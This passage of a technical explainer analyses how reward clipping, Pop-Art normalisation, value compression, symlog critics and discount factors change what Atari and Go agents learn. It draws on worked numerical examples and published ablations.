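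On the scale used to compare games, random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games, including a 0–0 tie in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median difference was +0.4% and the mean +34%. Despite the small median, scores in some games rose or fell by a large amount.

| Game | Random play | Human | Clipped | Unclipped with Pop-Art |
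|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 307 | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| *Centipede* | 2,091 | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| *Gopher* | 258 | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| *Frostbite* | 65 | 4,335 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
| *Video Pinball* | 16,257 | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| *Star Gunner* | 664 | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| *Time Pilot* | 3,568 | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |

The mean deserves little weight because it depends almost entirely on *Video Pinball*. The raw scores give a mean difference of +34% only if random play in that game scores 0. The published table lists a random score of 16,257, which is 1,411 points below the human score, so losing about 254,000 points counts as a drop of nearly 18,000%. Using the published random score, the mean difference is about −256% over all 57 games and +60% without *Video Pinball*.

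### Hunting ghosts and shooting motherships

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, only the agent with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts. It scored 83% more than the clipped agent and reached 70% of the human level instead of 36%. We would expect this if clipping had hidden the value of the ghosts.

In *Centipede*, losing a life sets off a stream of small rewards, as Dann and Thangarajah (2021) mention in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*. Clipping counts each of these as much as a large reward, so it could make dying look attractive to the agent. That might explain part of the ninefold gap in scores, though neither paper tests this.

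In *Time Pilot*, shooting the mothership earns many points and takes the player to the next level, and the Pop-Art agent learned to do this quickly. The clipped agent shot indiscriminately, which was safer and earned 8,339 points over a full game, compared with the Pop-Art agent's 4,870.

So the agent with the more accurate reward got the lower score, while clipping happened to push the other agent towards a strategy that lasted longer. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so they effectively planned only about a dozen seconds ahead, while the raw score counts every point until the game ends. Restoring the true size of each reward left this discounting in place, so an agent can be right to prefer the mothership under its own objective and still lose points over the whole game.

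This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because van Hasselt and colleagues did not report either agent's discounted return in raw points. If the clipped agent also scored higher on that measure, the Pop-Art agent had simply failed to learn its own task well.

### What the comparison can't separate

In other games, failed learning clearly explains part of the low scores. The Pop-Art agent scored 589 points in *Star Gunner*, fewer than random play, and also scored below random play in *Chopper Command* and *Wizard of Wor*. An agent that had learned to maximise discounted points should beat random play in a shooting game, so these scores provide little evidence about whether the unclipped objective is good.

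The Pop-Art agent also differed from the clipped agent because it no longer clipped its errors. Error clipping can change an agent's choices even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 20 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the game with no reward, so its average value is 18. An agent that clips its errors to the range from −1 to +1 treats each loss as an error of −1 instead of nearly −20. Its estimate therefore settles at about 19.9, and it prefers this action to a safe one worth 19. Removing error clipping corrects this mistake, which could explain some of the differences in play.

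A clearer test would train agents on unclipped rewards with and without Pop-Art, and would also add Pop-Art to an agent trained on clipped rewards. Van Hasselt and colleagues published no scores for an agent with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, and they took the clipped agent's scores from an earlier paper.

### Later tests with and without clipping

In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) ran all four combinations on a harder problem. They trained IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that collects experience on many machines, to play all 57 games with a single set of weights. The table shows the median score as a percentage of the human level.

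| | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without Pop-Art, removing the clipping stopped the agent from learning at all in at least half the games. With Pop-Art, removing it lowered the median score by less than 4 percentage points. The drop was about 8 points (from 101.5% to 93.7%) when test episodes started from positions in human play. So for the typical game, most of the harm from unclipped rewards came from the difficulty of optimising them, and the change of objective made little difference. The median doesn't show whether scores in individual games rose or fell.

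Pop-Art helped even with clipped rewards, because games still differ in how often they give rewards. Hessel and colleagues also checked whether the improvement came from the separate value output that Pop-Art needs for each game. An agent with these extra outputs but no normalisation did slightly worse than the original agent.

Pop-Art partly changes IMPALA's objective, because IMPALA also rewards randomness, measured as entropy. Pop-Art divides the updates for points by σ but not the updates for entropy, so the entropy reward counts for more when σ grows, as with the running standard deviation in PPO. Double DQN doesn't have this problem because it has no entropy reward.

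Schaul and colleagues found an advantage for clipped rewards in agents that each learned one game. They clipped neither errors nor gradients, so neither kind of clipping could explain the result. Their agent could also learn from raw rewards without extra scaling, mainly because its optimiser, Adam, adjusts the size of each update automatically. This weakens the case that clipping rewards helped by making optimisation easier, and strengthens the case that it helped by encouraging agents to collect many rewards of any size. However, they trained only one agent per game for each method.

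Schaul and colleagues also got different results for *Ms. Pac-Man* from the earlier ones. They found that an agent trained on clipped rewards could score more in this game, and in *Alien*, than one trained on raw points. Their agent had a memory, a discount factor of 0.997 and five times as many frames of training. Whether an agent benefits from seeing how many points a ghost is worth seems to depend on how well it can use that information.

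Pop-Art also had a problem in *Asterix*. Its running statistics jumped when the score counter reset at a million points, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. The Double DQN agents never had this problem because they averaged fewer than 20,000 points.

The ablation in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* compares PPO with and without reward clipping on 57 games, with three runs per game. Unclipped PPO did much worse. Adding five techniques from DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment, made up most of the difference, but unclipped PPO still did slightly worse than the clipped version. Nearly all of the improvement came from training the value network on logarithms of the returns and converting its predictions back to the original scale. This doesn't change the rewards, so most of unclipped PPO's shortfall must have come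 from optimisation.

One likely cause is PPO's limit on gradient size, which was 0.5 in these experiments. PPO usually adds the policy and value gradients together before applying the limit. If large returns make the value gradient 1,000 times as large as the policy gradient, the limit shrinks both, and the policy hardly changes. The runs also used the default settings of a standard PPO program, and researchers normally use such programs with clipped rewards.

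### Games whose rewards grow as play advances

Pop-Art evens out differences in reward size between games, but it uses the same μ and σ throughout a game. Dann and Thangarajah suspected that this would cause problems when rewards grow as the game progresses. They built *Ponglantis*, in which the agent plays *Pong* until it has scored 10 points and then plays *Atlantis*, where rewards are about 1,000 times larger.

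The Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the *Pong* phase, probably because σ jumps once the agent starts to reach *Atlantis*. If σ rises to 1,000, a point in *Pong* changes the normalised target by only 0.001, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. The agent then gets worse at *Pong* and no longer reaches *Atlantis*, where the rewards are large. Making the *Atlantis* rewards 10 times smaller didn't solve the problem, but making them 100 times smaller did. When Dann and Thangarajah put *Atlantis* first, the agent improved steadily, so the order of the rewards mattered as well as their size.

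Clipping largely avoids this problem because a reward in *Atlantis* counts no more than a point in *Pong*. *Video Pinball* has a milder version of the same structure. A bonus multiplier increases the points for each bumper until the player loses the ball, so an agent must first play well for small rewards. This may be one reason the Pop-Art agent scored so much less there than the agent trained on clipped rewards.

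Dann and Thangarajah's alternative, Spectral DQN, divides each reward into a first part of up to 1 point, a second of up to 2, a third of up to 4 and so on, and records the fraction of each part that is filled. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, because 1 + 2 + 0.875 × 4 = 6.5. The network learns a separate return for each part. Multiplying these returns by 1, 2, 4 and so on and adding the results gives the ordinary Q-value. The agent still maximises raw points, but large rewards no longer dominate small ones during training.

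Spectral DQN got much further in *Ponglantis*. In ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat Pop-Art in *Bowling*, *Chopper Command* and *Video Pinball*. Both methods maximise the same unclipped return, so the difference must come from how well they learn it. The unclipped objective therefore probably doesn't fully explain Pop-Art's low score in *Video Pinball*. Dann and Thangarajah did not train a clipped agent for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the fall from 309,942 to 56,287 points the objective caused.

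## Logarithms, square roots and win-or-loss scoring

Squashing functions, such as logarithms and square roots, fall between clipping, which discards the size of a reward, and Pop-Art, which keeps it. They preserve the order of numbers but shrink large ones much more than small ones. A developer can apply such a function to each reward, to the agent's estimate of future points, or to the result of a whole game, and this choice can affect which policy is optimal.

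### A logarithm on each reward

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced DQfD, a version of DQN that starts by learning from recordings of human play. It replaces each reward r with

sign(r) × ln(1 + |r|)

Suppose an agent can collect either one reward of 100 or ten rewards of 5, with no discounting. The single reward is worth twice as many points. After the logarithm, it is worth 4.62 and the ten small rewards total 17.92, so the optimal choice changes even though the rewards are certain. Three rewards of 5, which total 5.38, would be enough to change it. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, each extra reward of 5 multiplies the single reward needed to match them by about 6. Matching all ten would take a single reward of about 60 million points.

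The logarithm still distorts choices less than clipping does. In the bowling example, the hard throw averages 1.20 after the logarithm and the easy one 0.69, so the agent correctly chooses the hard throw.

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a 1,600-point ghost is worth as much as 64 pellets of 25 points each. Taking the logarithm of each reward reduces this to 2.3 pellets, which isn't enough to justify the 19-step detour in the earlier example. An agent with logarithmic rewards and γ = 0.99 would take the detour only if the ghost were worth more than 10¹⁷ points.

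Hester and colleagues found that DQfD scored higher than the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games, counting the games' own points rather than the rewards used in training. The agent also had demonstrations, pre-training and several extra losses, so these scores are weak evidence about the logarithm's effect.

### Compressing the estimate of future points

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the Q-values. Their function is

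h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

It turns 100 into about 10 and 10,000 into about 199. The network learns compressed values, but the program does its sums in game points. To compute a learning target, it takes the network's best value for the next state, undoes the compression, multiplies by γ, adds the raw reward and compresses the result:

target = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(best compressed value in the next state))

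Pohlen and colleagues average this target over the possible outcomes and call the result the transformed Bellman operator. They show in Proposition 3.1 that applying this operator repeatedly leads to h(Q\*), the compressed version of the true optimal Q-values, if h only multiplies by a positive constant, or if h is increasing and the environment is deterministic.

The first case is the same as multiplying all rewards by that constant. For the second, start from the Bellman equation without chance:

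Q\* = r + γ × (best Q\* in the next state)

Apply h to both sides, and write the Q\* on the right as h⁻¹(h(Q\*)), which changes nothing:

h(Q\*) = h(r + γ × h⁻¹(best h(Q\*) in the next state))

The right-hand side is now the target for a network whose values are h(Q\*). Those values therefore equal their own targets, and further updates leave them unchanged. Since h is increasing, the action with the highest Q\* also has the highest h(Q\*), so the optimal policy stays the same.

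In a deterministic environment, the same substitution shows that each update is an ordinary Bellman update followed by compression. Ordinary updates converge to Q\* from any starting point, so these updates converge to the compressed Q\*.

The table compares the two uses of compression in cases without chance. In each cell, the first number belongs to the first option.

| Choice | Raw return | Logarithm on each reward | h on the value |
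|---|---|---|---|
| One reward of 100, or ten of 5 (no discounting) | 100, 50 | 4.62, 17.92 | 10.05, 6.64 |
| Dive to the wreck, or surface (γ = 0.9) | 72.9, 30 | 3.36, 3.43 | 8.33, 4.87 |
| Ghost first, or pellets only (γ = 0.99) | 2,771, 1,585 | 177, 207 | 79.4, 54.7 |

The logarithm reverses all three choices, including the one in the submarine game, while compressing the value with h reverses none. The difference comes from where the function acts, since applying a logarithm to the value in place of h would also preserve all three choices.

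### A sure 35 points or an even chance of 99

When outcomes are random, the proof fails because the Bellman equation contains an average. The compressed optimal value is h(average outcome), but the network learns the average of h(outcome). These are equal when h is linear, but not when it is a square root.

Suppose an agent can take 35 points for certain or gamble on an even chance of 99 points or nothing. The gamble is better, because it averages 49.5. After compression, the three outcomes are

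h(35) = 6 − 1 + 0.35 = 5.35

h(99) = 10 − 1 + 0.99 = 9.99

h(0) = 0

The network's value for the gamble settles at half of 9.99, or 4.995. Undoing the compression turns this into about 31.3 points. The gamble now appears to be worth less than the certain 35 points, so the agent takes the 35 points.

When an agent switches from the gamble to the sure reward, its average score falls from 49.5 to 35, but its compressed value rises from 4.995 to 5.35, so a developer who plots the network's values would see an improvement.

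With losses, the error goes the other way. If the agent must choose between losing 35 points and an even chance of losing 99 or nothing, the compressed value is −5.35 for the sure loss and averages −4.995 for the gamble. The agent therefore takes the gamble, although it loses 49.5 points on average.

The size of the numbers also matters, because h is close to linear near zero, where it roughly halves its input, and at very large values, where the 0.01z term dominates. The agent chooses correctly if we divide all the points in the first gamble by 100 (0.165 against 0.210) or multiply them by 10,000 (4,091 against 5,447). Even multiplying all rewards by a positive constant can therefore change the optimal policy of an agent that compresses its values.

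The error can also build up over several uncertain steps, such as the submarine's four dives in the current, each of which succeeds with probability 0.7.

| Before which dive | True value, γ = 0.9 | Value learned with compression |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 70.0 | 55.0 |
| Third | 44.1 | 27.6 |
| Second | 27.8 | 14.1 |
| First | 17.5 | 7.4 |

Each row includes the error from the row above and adds its own. At the start, diving seems to be worth less than half its true value. If the only alternative were a fish worth 10 points, the agent would shoot the fish instead of diving.

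### How small the discount factor must be

Pohlen and colleagues also proved that the estimates converge when outcomes are random, if γ is small enough. They did this by tracking how an error in the next state's compressed value affects the new target.

The slope of h is 0.51 at zero and falls towards 0.01 for very large values. Undoing the compression can therefore multiply an error by up to 1/0.01 = 100. Discounting multiplies it by γ, and compressing again multiplies it by at most 0.51. Overall, the error grows by a factor of at most

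100 × γ × 0.51 = 51γ

If 51γ is below 1, which means γ is below about 0.02, every update shrinks the error and the estimates converge. The agent in the paper used a discount factor of 0.999. Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that this exceeds the bound and leave the question to future work.

The bound is very pessimistic because it combines the steepest and flattest parts of the curve. An error can grow by a factor of 51γ only if the next state has an enormous value and the transition to it carries an almost equally large penalty. This can't happen without negative rewards. If the next state is worth V, the target is then at least h(γV), and the slope of h at γV is at most 1/√γ times its slope at V. Each update therefore multiplies errors by at most γ/√γ = √γ, so estimates that start at zero or above converge for every γ below 1.

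Convergence is therefore a smaller problem than one might expect from the 0.02, at least in games without penalties. But in games with chance, the estimates can converge to the wrong values, such as 31.3 for a gamble worth 49.5. Pohlen and colleagues acknowledge that in such games, the values their method converges to might not be h(Q\*).

### What the agents scored

Pohlen and colleagues built the compression into Ape-X DQfD, an agent that learned from human demonstrations, as DQfD did, and from 128 copies of itself playing in parallel. It also planned further ahead than its predecessors. With a larger network, it did at least as well as an average human in 40 of 42 games, compared with 25 for the original DQfD and 32 for Rainbow, which combines several improvements to DQN. Ape-X DQfD was the first agent based on deep reinforcement learning to complete the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

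In *Bowling*, the agent with the standard network scored 216, compared with 161 for an average human and 149 for the best demonstration. DQfD, which applies a logarithm to each reward, scored 97. Rainbow scored 30, slightly less than random play. We would expect this pattern if reward changes had lowered the earlier agents' scores, but the agents differ in too many other ways for us to conclude that this was the cause.

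The ablation study is more informative. On six games, Pohlen and colleagues replaced the transformed operator with the ordinary one and left everything else unchanged. Training remained stable, but the agent did significantly worse. The ordinary operator has the correct optimal policy whether or not the environment involves chance, so the compression must have helped by making the values easier to learn. This benefit outweighed any harm from the bias, at least on average over these games.

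They also tried Pop-Art in place of the compression. This agent learned in some games but did significantly worse overall. They suspect the demonstrations caused this, because large rewards appear in them from the beginning, before Pop-Art's running statistics have had time to adapt.

Several later agents kept the function. Agent57 (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) was the first agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. Both it and its predecessor R2D2, which beat the benchmark in 52 games, learn from compressed values. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, uses the same kind of compression and beat the benchmark in 51 games.

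Agent57 has one network for the game's points and another for exploration bonuses, and it must combine their values to choose an action. The correct way to combine them is to undo both compressions, add the results and compress the sum. Badia and colleagues instead add the compressed values directly.

With equal weights, this can change the agent's choice even without any randomness. An action worth 99 points and no bonus has a compressed total of 9.99. An action worth 35 points and a bonus of 35 has a compressed total of 10.70, so the agent chooses it even though its uncompressed total is only 70. Badia and colleagues compared the two methods and found little difference in performance. The error disappears when the weight on the bonuses is close to zero, as it is for the policies that aim for points.

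### From Q-learning to actor-critic agents

de la Cruz, Du and Taylor (2018), in *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to use the transformed operator in A3C, an actor-critic algorithm. They report that it improved A3C's performance, both with and without pre-training on human play. They tested it on six games, in a deterministic version of the Atari software.

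Proposition 3.1 doesn't cover this A3C agent, even in a deterministic game. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, so its estimates don't average over the agent's exploration. A3C estimates the value of its current policy, which is random, and an entropy reward keeps it random. The agent therefore averages compressed outcomes over its own random actions, so it undervalues a situation that offers either 99 points or nothing, depending on its next move. The error shrinks as the policy becomes more predictable.

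The formula printed in the paper also compresses the wrong quantity. It is meant to sum as many as 20 rewards and the value of the state that follows, then compress the total. Instead, it compresses each reward separately and includes the later value in every term. With five steps and no rewards, the target would be almost five times the value of the state the agent reaches. An agent could hardly learn from such targets, so this is probably a misplaced bracket, but it shows how easily a return transformation can become a reward transformation.

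### How much chance there is in Atari

The Atari emulator is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point produce the same game. The usual evaluation begins with a random number of idle steps, but this varies only the starting position. The guarantee for deterministic environments therefore nearly applies here.

It doesn't apply fully, because the agent doesn't see the complete state of the game. If a hidden counter determines where the next enemy appears, the enemy's position looks random to the agent. The network then has to average the compressed values over the possibilities.

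Many researchers also add randomness so that agents can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) describes the common method of sticky actions. With probability 25%, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Pohlen and colleagues don't list sticky actions among their settings.

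Sticky actions make an agent with compressed values too cautious mainly where one mistimed move loses a life or a large prize. For most moves, a repeated action changes little. If it lowers the future return from 99 to 95 half the time, the compressed average corresponds to 96.99 points instead of 97. But suppose a jump is worth 99 points, and a quarter of the time a repeated action sends the player into a pit, where it scores nothing. The true average is then 74.25 points, but the compressed average corresponds to about 61, so the agent would prefer a safe path worth 65.

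Trained agents often score differently when researchers change the kind of randomness in a game. *STORI* (2025) tested DreamerV3, which compresses its value estimates, on several variants of *Breakout*, and DreamerV3's average score ranged from about 2 to 61. However, randomness can make a game harder for any agent, and the scores of STORM, the other agent tested, also varied a great deal. Measuring the effect of compression would require testing the same agent with and without it on the same variants.

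### Averaging in game points

Averaging the outcomes before compressing them avoids the bias. Van Seijen and colleagues do this for a logarithm, which is much more sensitive to chance than a square root. With the settings they used on Atari, a plain logarithmic update would value the even chance of 99 points or nothing at about 1.3 points.

Logarithmic Q-learning uses two step sizes. The program first uses one to move the current estimate a small part of the way towards the new outcome, in game points. It then takes the logarithm of the result and uses the other to move the network's value towards that. Suppose the estimate is 49.5 and the first step size is 0.1. An outcome of 99 gives a target of 54.45, and an outcome of 0 gives 44.55. These targets are so close together that the logarithm is almost a straight line between them, so the average of their logarithms is close to the logarithm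 of their average.

A small error remains as long as the first step size stays fixed. The value of the gamble settles at about 46.9 with a step size of 0.1 and about 49.3 with 0.01. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true Q-values if the first step size shrinks to zero and the product of the two step sizes meets the usual conditions for Q-learning.

They also checked the effect on a chain of 50 states in which each move goes the wrong way with probability 0.25. Without the averaging step, the error in the Q-values never came close to zero. On Atari, they tested the method with sticky actions and kept the first step size at 0.1, so their agent had less bias but not the full guarantee.

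The logarithm is undefined for negative numbers, so the program learns two values, one for the rewards and one for the size of the penalties. It converts both back to points before subtracting the penalties from the rewards. Unlike the simple addition in Agent57, this preserves the ranking of the actions.

### Predicting a distribution

Another solution is to predict the probability of each possible return instead of a single number. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) use this approach for DreamerV3 in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. The critic, which is the part of the agent that estimates values, spreads its prediction over 255 buckets, each standing for a certain return. If a return falls between two buckets, the program splits the weight between them, with more going to the closer one.

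The buckets are evenly spaced on a compressed scale. Hafner and colleagues call the compression symlog, and it uses the same formula that DQfD applies to each reward. Here it determines only which returns the buckets represent.

Compression lets a few buckets cover a huge range of returns. For PPO agents without compression, *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* spaced 255 buckets evenly from −15,000 to 15,000 for unclipped Atari rewards. Neighbouring buckets are then about 118 points apart, which is coarse for a game that awards 25 points at a time. With symlog, buckets near zero are about 0.17 points apart, and the outermost buckets represent returns of nearly 500 million.

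For the gamble between 99 points and nothing, a well-trained critic gives half the probability to buckets near 99 and half to the bucket at 0. The program can turn this distribution into a single value in two ways.

- It can average the compressed values and then undo the compression. The average of 4.605 and 0 is 2.303, which corresponds to 9 points.
- It can convert each bucket to points first and then average. This gives the correct value of 49.5.

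The original DreamerV3, from January 2023, averages before undoing the compression. The April 2024 version places the buckets directly at their values in points, so its average is correct and the compression affects only how finely the critic can distinguish returns of different sizes. MuZero also predicts a distribution over compressed values, but it averages before undoing the compression, so predicting a distribution isn't enough to remove the bias.

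In the original DreamerV3, the bias affected only part of the return the policy learned from. The agent adds up predicted rewards, in points, over imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. It uses the critic's estimate for what comes later, and also blends that estimate in at earlier steps. The bias therefore affects a gamble less if it pays off within a few steps than if its result lies beyond the imagined sequence.

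### Compressing the result of a whole game

A developer could also apply h to the total score at the end of a game, including the points the agent already has. At the start of a game, an agent that maximises the average of h(total score) takes the sure 35 points. If it already has 10,000 points, it takes the gamble, because h is almost straight between 10,000 and 10,099. The best action therefore depends on the score so far, so the score has to be part of the state. Agents that compress their value estimates don't have this problem, because those estimates cover only future points.

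A game of Go ends with a margin in points, but a win by half a point normally counts as much as a win by 50. Go programs therefore usually learn from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which is the sign of the final margin.

Suppose a program can choose between a cautious and an ambitious plan.

| Plan | If it wins | If it loses | Average margin | Average of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
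| Cautious | By 1 point, probability 0.9 | By 1 point, probability 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ambitious | By 20 points, probability 0.7 | By 5 points, probability 0.3 | 12.5 | 0.4 |

A program that maximises its average margin chooses the ambitious plan and loses 30% of its games, while one that maximises the sign of the margin chooses the cautious plan and loses 10%. Taking the sign reverses the choice, as it often does in Atari games, but here the sign is the intended goal and maximising the margin would distort it.

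This works because the function acts on the whole result. Applying the same function to each gain or loss during the game would produce a poor Go player. A program that captured a single stone ten times and then lost a group of 30 would score +9 despite being 20 stones behind.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the world's best Go players, learned from wins and losses and became known for narrow victories. In May 2017, it won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point. That margin does not show that the game was close, because maximising the chance of winning does not favour a ten-point lead over a half-point lead that is just as safe.

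Such a program can be a poor teacher. When it is almost certain to win, many moves have nearly the same value, so it may choose one that gives away several points. When it is almost certain to lose, as it may be at the start of a handicap game against a weaker player, all moves look almost equally bad.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a program that adds a term for the score to make it more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. If x is the final margin, the program maximises the average of

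sign(x) + c × f((x − x₀)/b)

where b is the width of the board and f is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search for a move, the program sets x₀ to the margin it currently expects. The curve is steepest there, so the program has a reason to gain a few more points even if it is far ahead or far behind. Because f flattens out, very large wins add little, and the program doesn't chase unlikely ones.

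The extra term doesn't change the choice between the two plans above. With x₀ = 0, c = 0.5, a 19×19 board and a scaled arctangent for f, the cautious plan is worth 0.81 and the ambitious one 0.56.

But the term can still make the program lose games it could have won. With the same settings, it would give up a guaranteed half-point win for a gamble that wins by 60 points with probability 0.84 and otherwise loses by half a point. Lowering c to 0.4 raises the required probability to about 0.87.

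## The discount factor: points that come late

Researchers judge an Atari agent by the plain sum of its points, so a point in the last second of a game counts as much as one in the first. During training, the agent multiplies each reward by γ once for every decision that passes before the reward arrives. So even an agent that learns from raw points, without clipping or compression, is trained on an objective that differs from its score and depends on the developer's choice of γ.

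Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 10 points after n decisions. The later points are worth more if 10γⁿ > 1, or equivalently if n < ln 10/(−ln γ). Atari agents usually make 15 decisions a second, because the console draws 60 frames a second and each action lasts four frames.

| γ | Weight of a point 1,000 decisions away | 10 points later beat 1 point now within | In playing time |
|---|---|---|---|
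| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 229 decisions | 15 seconds |
| 0.997 | 0.05 | 766 decisions | 51 seconds |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 2,301 decisions | 153 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 23,024 decisions | 26 minutes |

Most Atari agents before 2018 used a discount factor of 0.99, which Pohlen and colleagues describe as the highest value that allowed stable learning on all games. An agent with this setting prefers 1 point now to 10 points 16 seconds later. The same short horizon may have lowered the unclipped agent's score in *Time Pilot*.

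### Skiing

In *Skiing*, the player steers downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time, but this penalty is applied at the finish, perhaps half a minute after the mistake. Badia and colleagues write that the game gives its whole reward at the end, while Schaul and colleagues describe a negative reward at every step. The most likely explanation is that the game gives a negative reward for elapsed time at each step and adds the gate penalties at the finish. The numbers below assume this.

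The best possible score is −3,272, so each point probably represents a hundredth of a second. If so, a perfect run takes about 33 seconds, or 490 decisions. The agent loses 6.7 points per decision and 500 per missed gate.

| γ | Penalty for missing the first gate, as valued at the start | Cost of never finishing | Missed gates that make never finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 667 | 2 or more |
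| 0.997 | 115 | 2,222 | 5 or more |
| 0.999 | 306 | 6,667 | 14 or more |
| 0.9999 | 476 | 66,667 | 134 or more |

At γ = 0.99, steering through the first gate is still the right choice if it takes an extra second, but only by about 3 points in a return of about −660. A perfect learner would make a clean run at any γ in the table, but a network would have to estimate its values to within half a percent to detect that difference.

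Discounting can also change the best action for an agent that has already missed some gates. If the skier can stop, never finishing loses 6.7/(1 − γ) points, or 667 at γ = 0.99, while crossing the line with two missed gates loses 1,000. The agent therefore gets a higher return by standing still just short of the finish, even though its raw score keeps falling. If the game gave its whole reward at the end, an agent that never finished would get a return of 0 at every γ below 1, which is better than any completed run, unless a time limit forced the game to give the reward.

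Some agents scored far worse than random play, which averages −17,098. NGU, Agent57's predecessor, scored −24,271, and MuZero scored −29,968. Stalling could produce such scores, but Badia and colleagues don't describe how these agents skied, and NGU also received bonuses for novelty.

### Letting the raw score choose γ

Agent57 trains 32 policies at once, each with its own discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 and its own weight on novelty bonuses. The policies with the lowest novelty weights have the highest discount factors.

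Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picks the policy to play, favouring policies that have scored well and those it has rarely tried. It uses only scores from recent episodes, because the policies keep changing during training. Each policy is still trained to maximise a discounted return, but the algorithm chooses between policies by their undiscounted scores, which are what researchers report.

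Badia and colleagues also added this mechanism to R2D2, which has no novelty bonuses, so the agent's policies differ only in γ. They compared this agent with a version of R2D2 that uses the same learning rule but one fixed discount factor, normally 0.997.

| Player | Discount factor | *Skiing* score |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Fixed at its usual value | −14,576 |
| R2D2 | Fixed at 0.9999 | −4,596 |
| R2D2 | Chosen by the bandit | −3,851 |
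| NGU with the bandit | Chosen by the bandit | −4,052 |
| Agent57 | Chosen by the bandit | −4,203 |
| Human | – | −4,337 |

Fixing γ at 0.9999 accounts for about 10,000 of the 10,700 points that R2D2 gained, so most of the improvement in this game comes from the longer horizon. Badia and colleagues write that this setting exceeds the human score, but the average in their table is slightly below it.

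They also report that using 0.9999 on all games makes R2D2 very unstable and lowers its final performance. Scores on ten difficult games were mixed. Compared with the usual setting, R2D2's score rose from 6,566 to 14,815 in *Solaris* but fell from 34,601 to 22,480 in *Private Eye*, with large differences between runs. The bandit removes the need to pick one value for every game. Across all 57 games, it raised R2D2's median score from about 1,460% to 2,360% of the human level.

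Agent57's preferred discount factor also changed during training. In *Skiing*, it settled on a high value as soon as it began to learn. In *Beam Rider* and *Crazy Climber*, the agent started with low values and more exploration, then moved to higher values.

A long horizon requires a lot of data. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for *Skiing*, or about 41 years of continuous play. Badia and colleagues explain that a high discount factor makes returns vary more, so the agent needs more experience to learn from them.

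In *James Bond*, R2D2 with a fixed discount factor learned to clear the game and scored about 30,000 points. When the bandit chose very high discount factors, R2D2 learned to delay the end of the game and scored about 140,000. The second policy is much better by raw score, but someone who wanted the agent to complete the mission might prefer the first.

### Making 0.999 usable

Pohlen and colleagues raised γ from 0.99 to 0.999 in Ape-X DQfD. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewards can be several hundred decisions apart. A reward 300 decisions away has a weight of 0.05 at γ = 0.99 and 0.74 at γ = 0.999.

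Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes learning less stable. When the next reward is far away, the values of two successive states differ by 1% at γ = 0.99 but by only 0.1% at γ = 0.999. The two screens also look almost identical, so an update that raises the network's estimate for the current state tends to raise its estimate for the next state too. The learning target includes that second estimate, so the target also rises and the error can keep growing.

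To prevent this, Pohlen and colleagues added a temporal consistency loss, which penalises updates that change the estimate for the next state. In tests on six games, the agent learned faster at first without the loss, but its performance later collapsed, and the program often crashed with numerical errors.

This ablation shows that the extra loss was necessary for stable training in the paper's set-up. It doesn't show how many points the higher discount factor gained, because the paper has no run of the same agent with a discount factor of 0.99. The paper's 42 games also did not include *Skiing*.

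Discounting still affected how the agent played. Pohlen and colleagues compared the agent's best episodes with the best human demonstrations in three games and found that the agent used its time more efficiently. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it matched the human's score but reached it sooner, which increases the discounted return but not the raw score.

### When the choice of γ doesn't matter

In a task with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a task has at least one policy, called Blackwell-optimal, that remains optimal for every discount factor from some point up to 1. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove the stronger result that every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal when the discount factor is above some threshold below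 1.

Suppose one path pays 13 points on the second step, and another pays 4 points on the first step and 10 on the third. The returns are 13γ and 4 + 10γ², so the second path is better when

10γ² − 13γ + 4 = 10(γ − 0.5)(γ − 0.8) > 0

This is true below 0.5 and above 0.8.

| γ | 13 points on step 2 | 4 on step 1, 10 on step 3 | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 5.6 | Second |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 7.6 | First |
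| 0.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 | Second |
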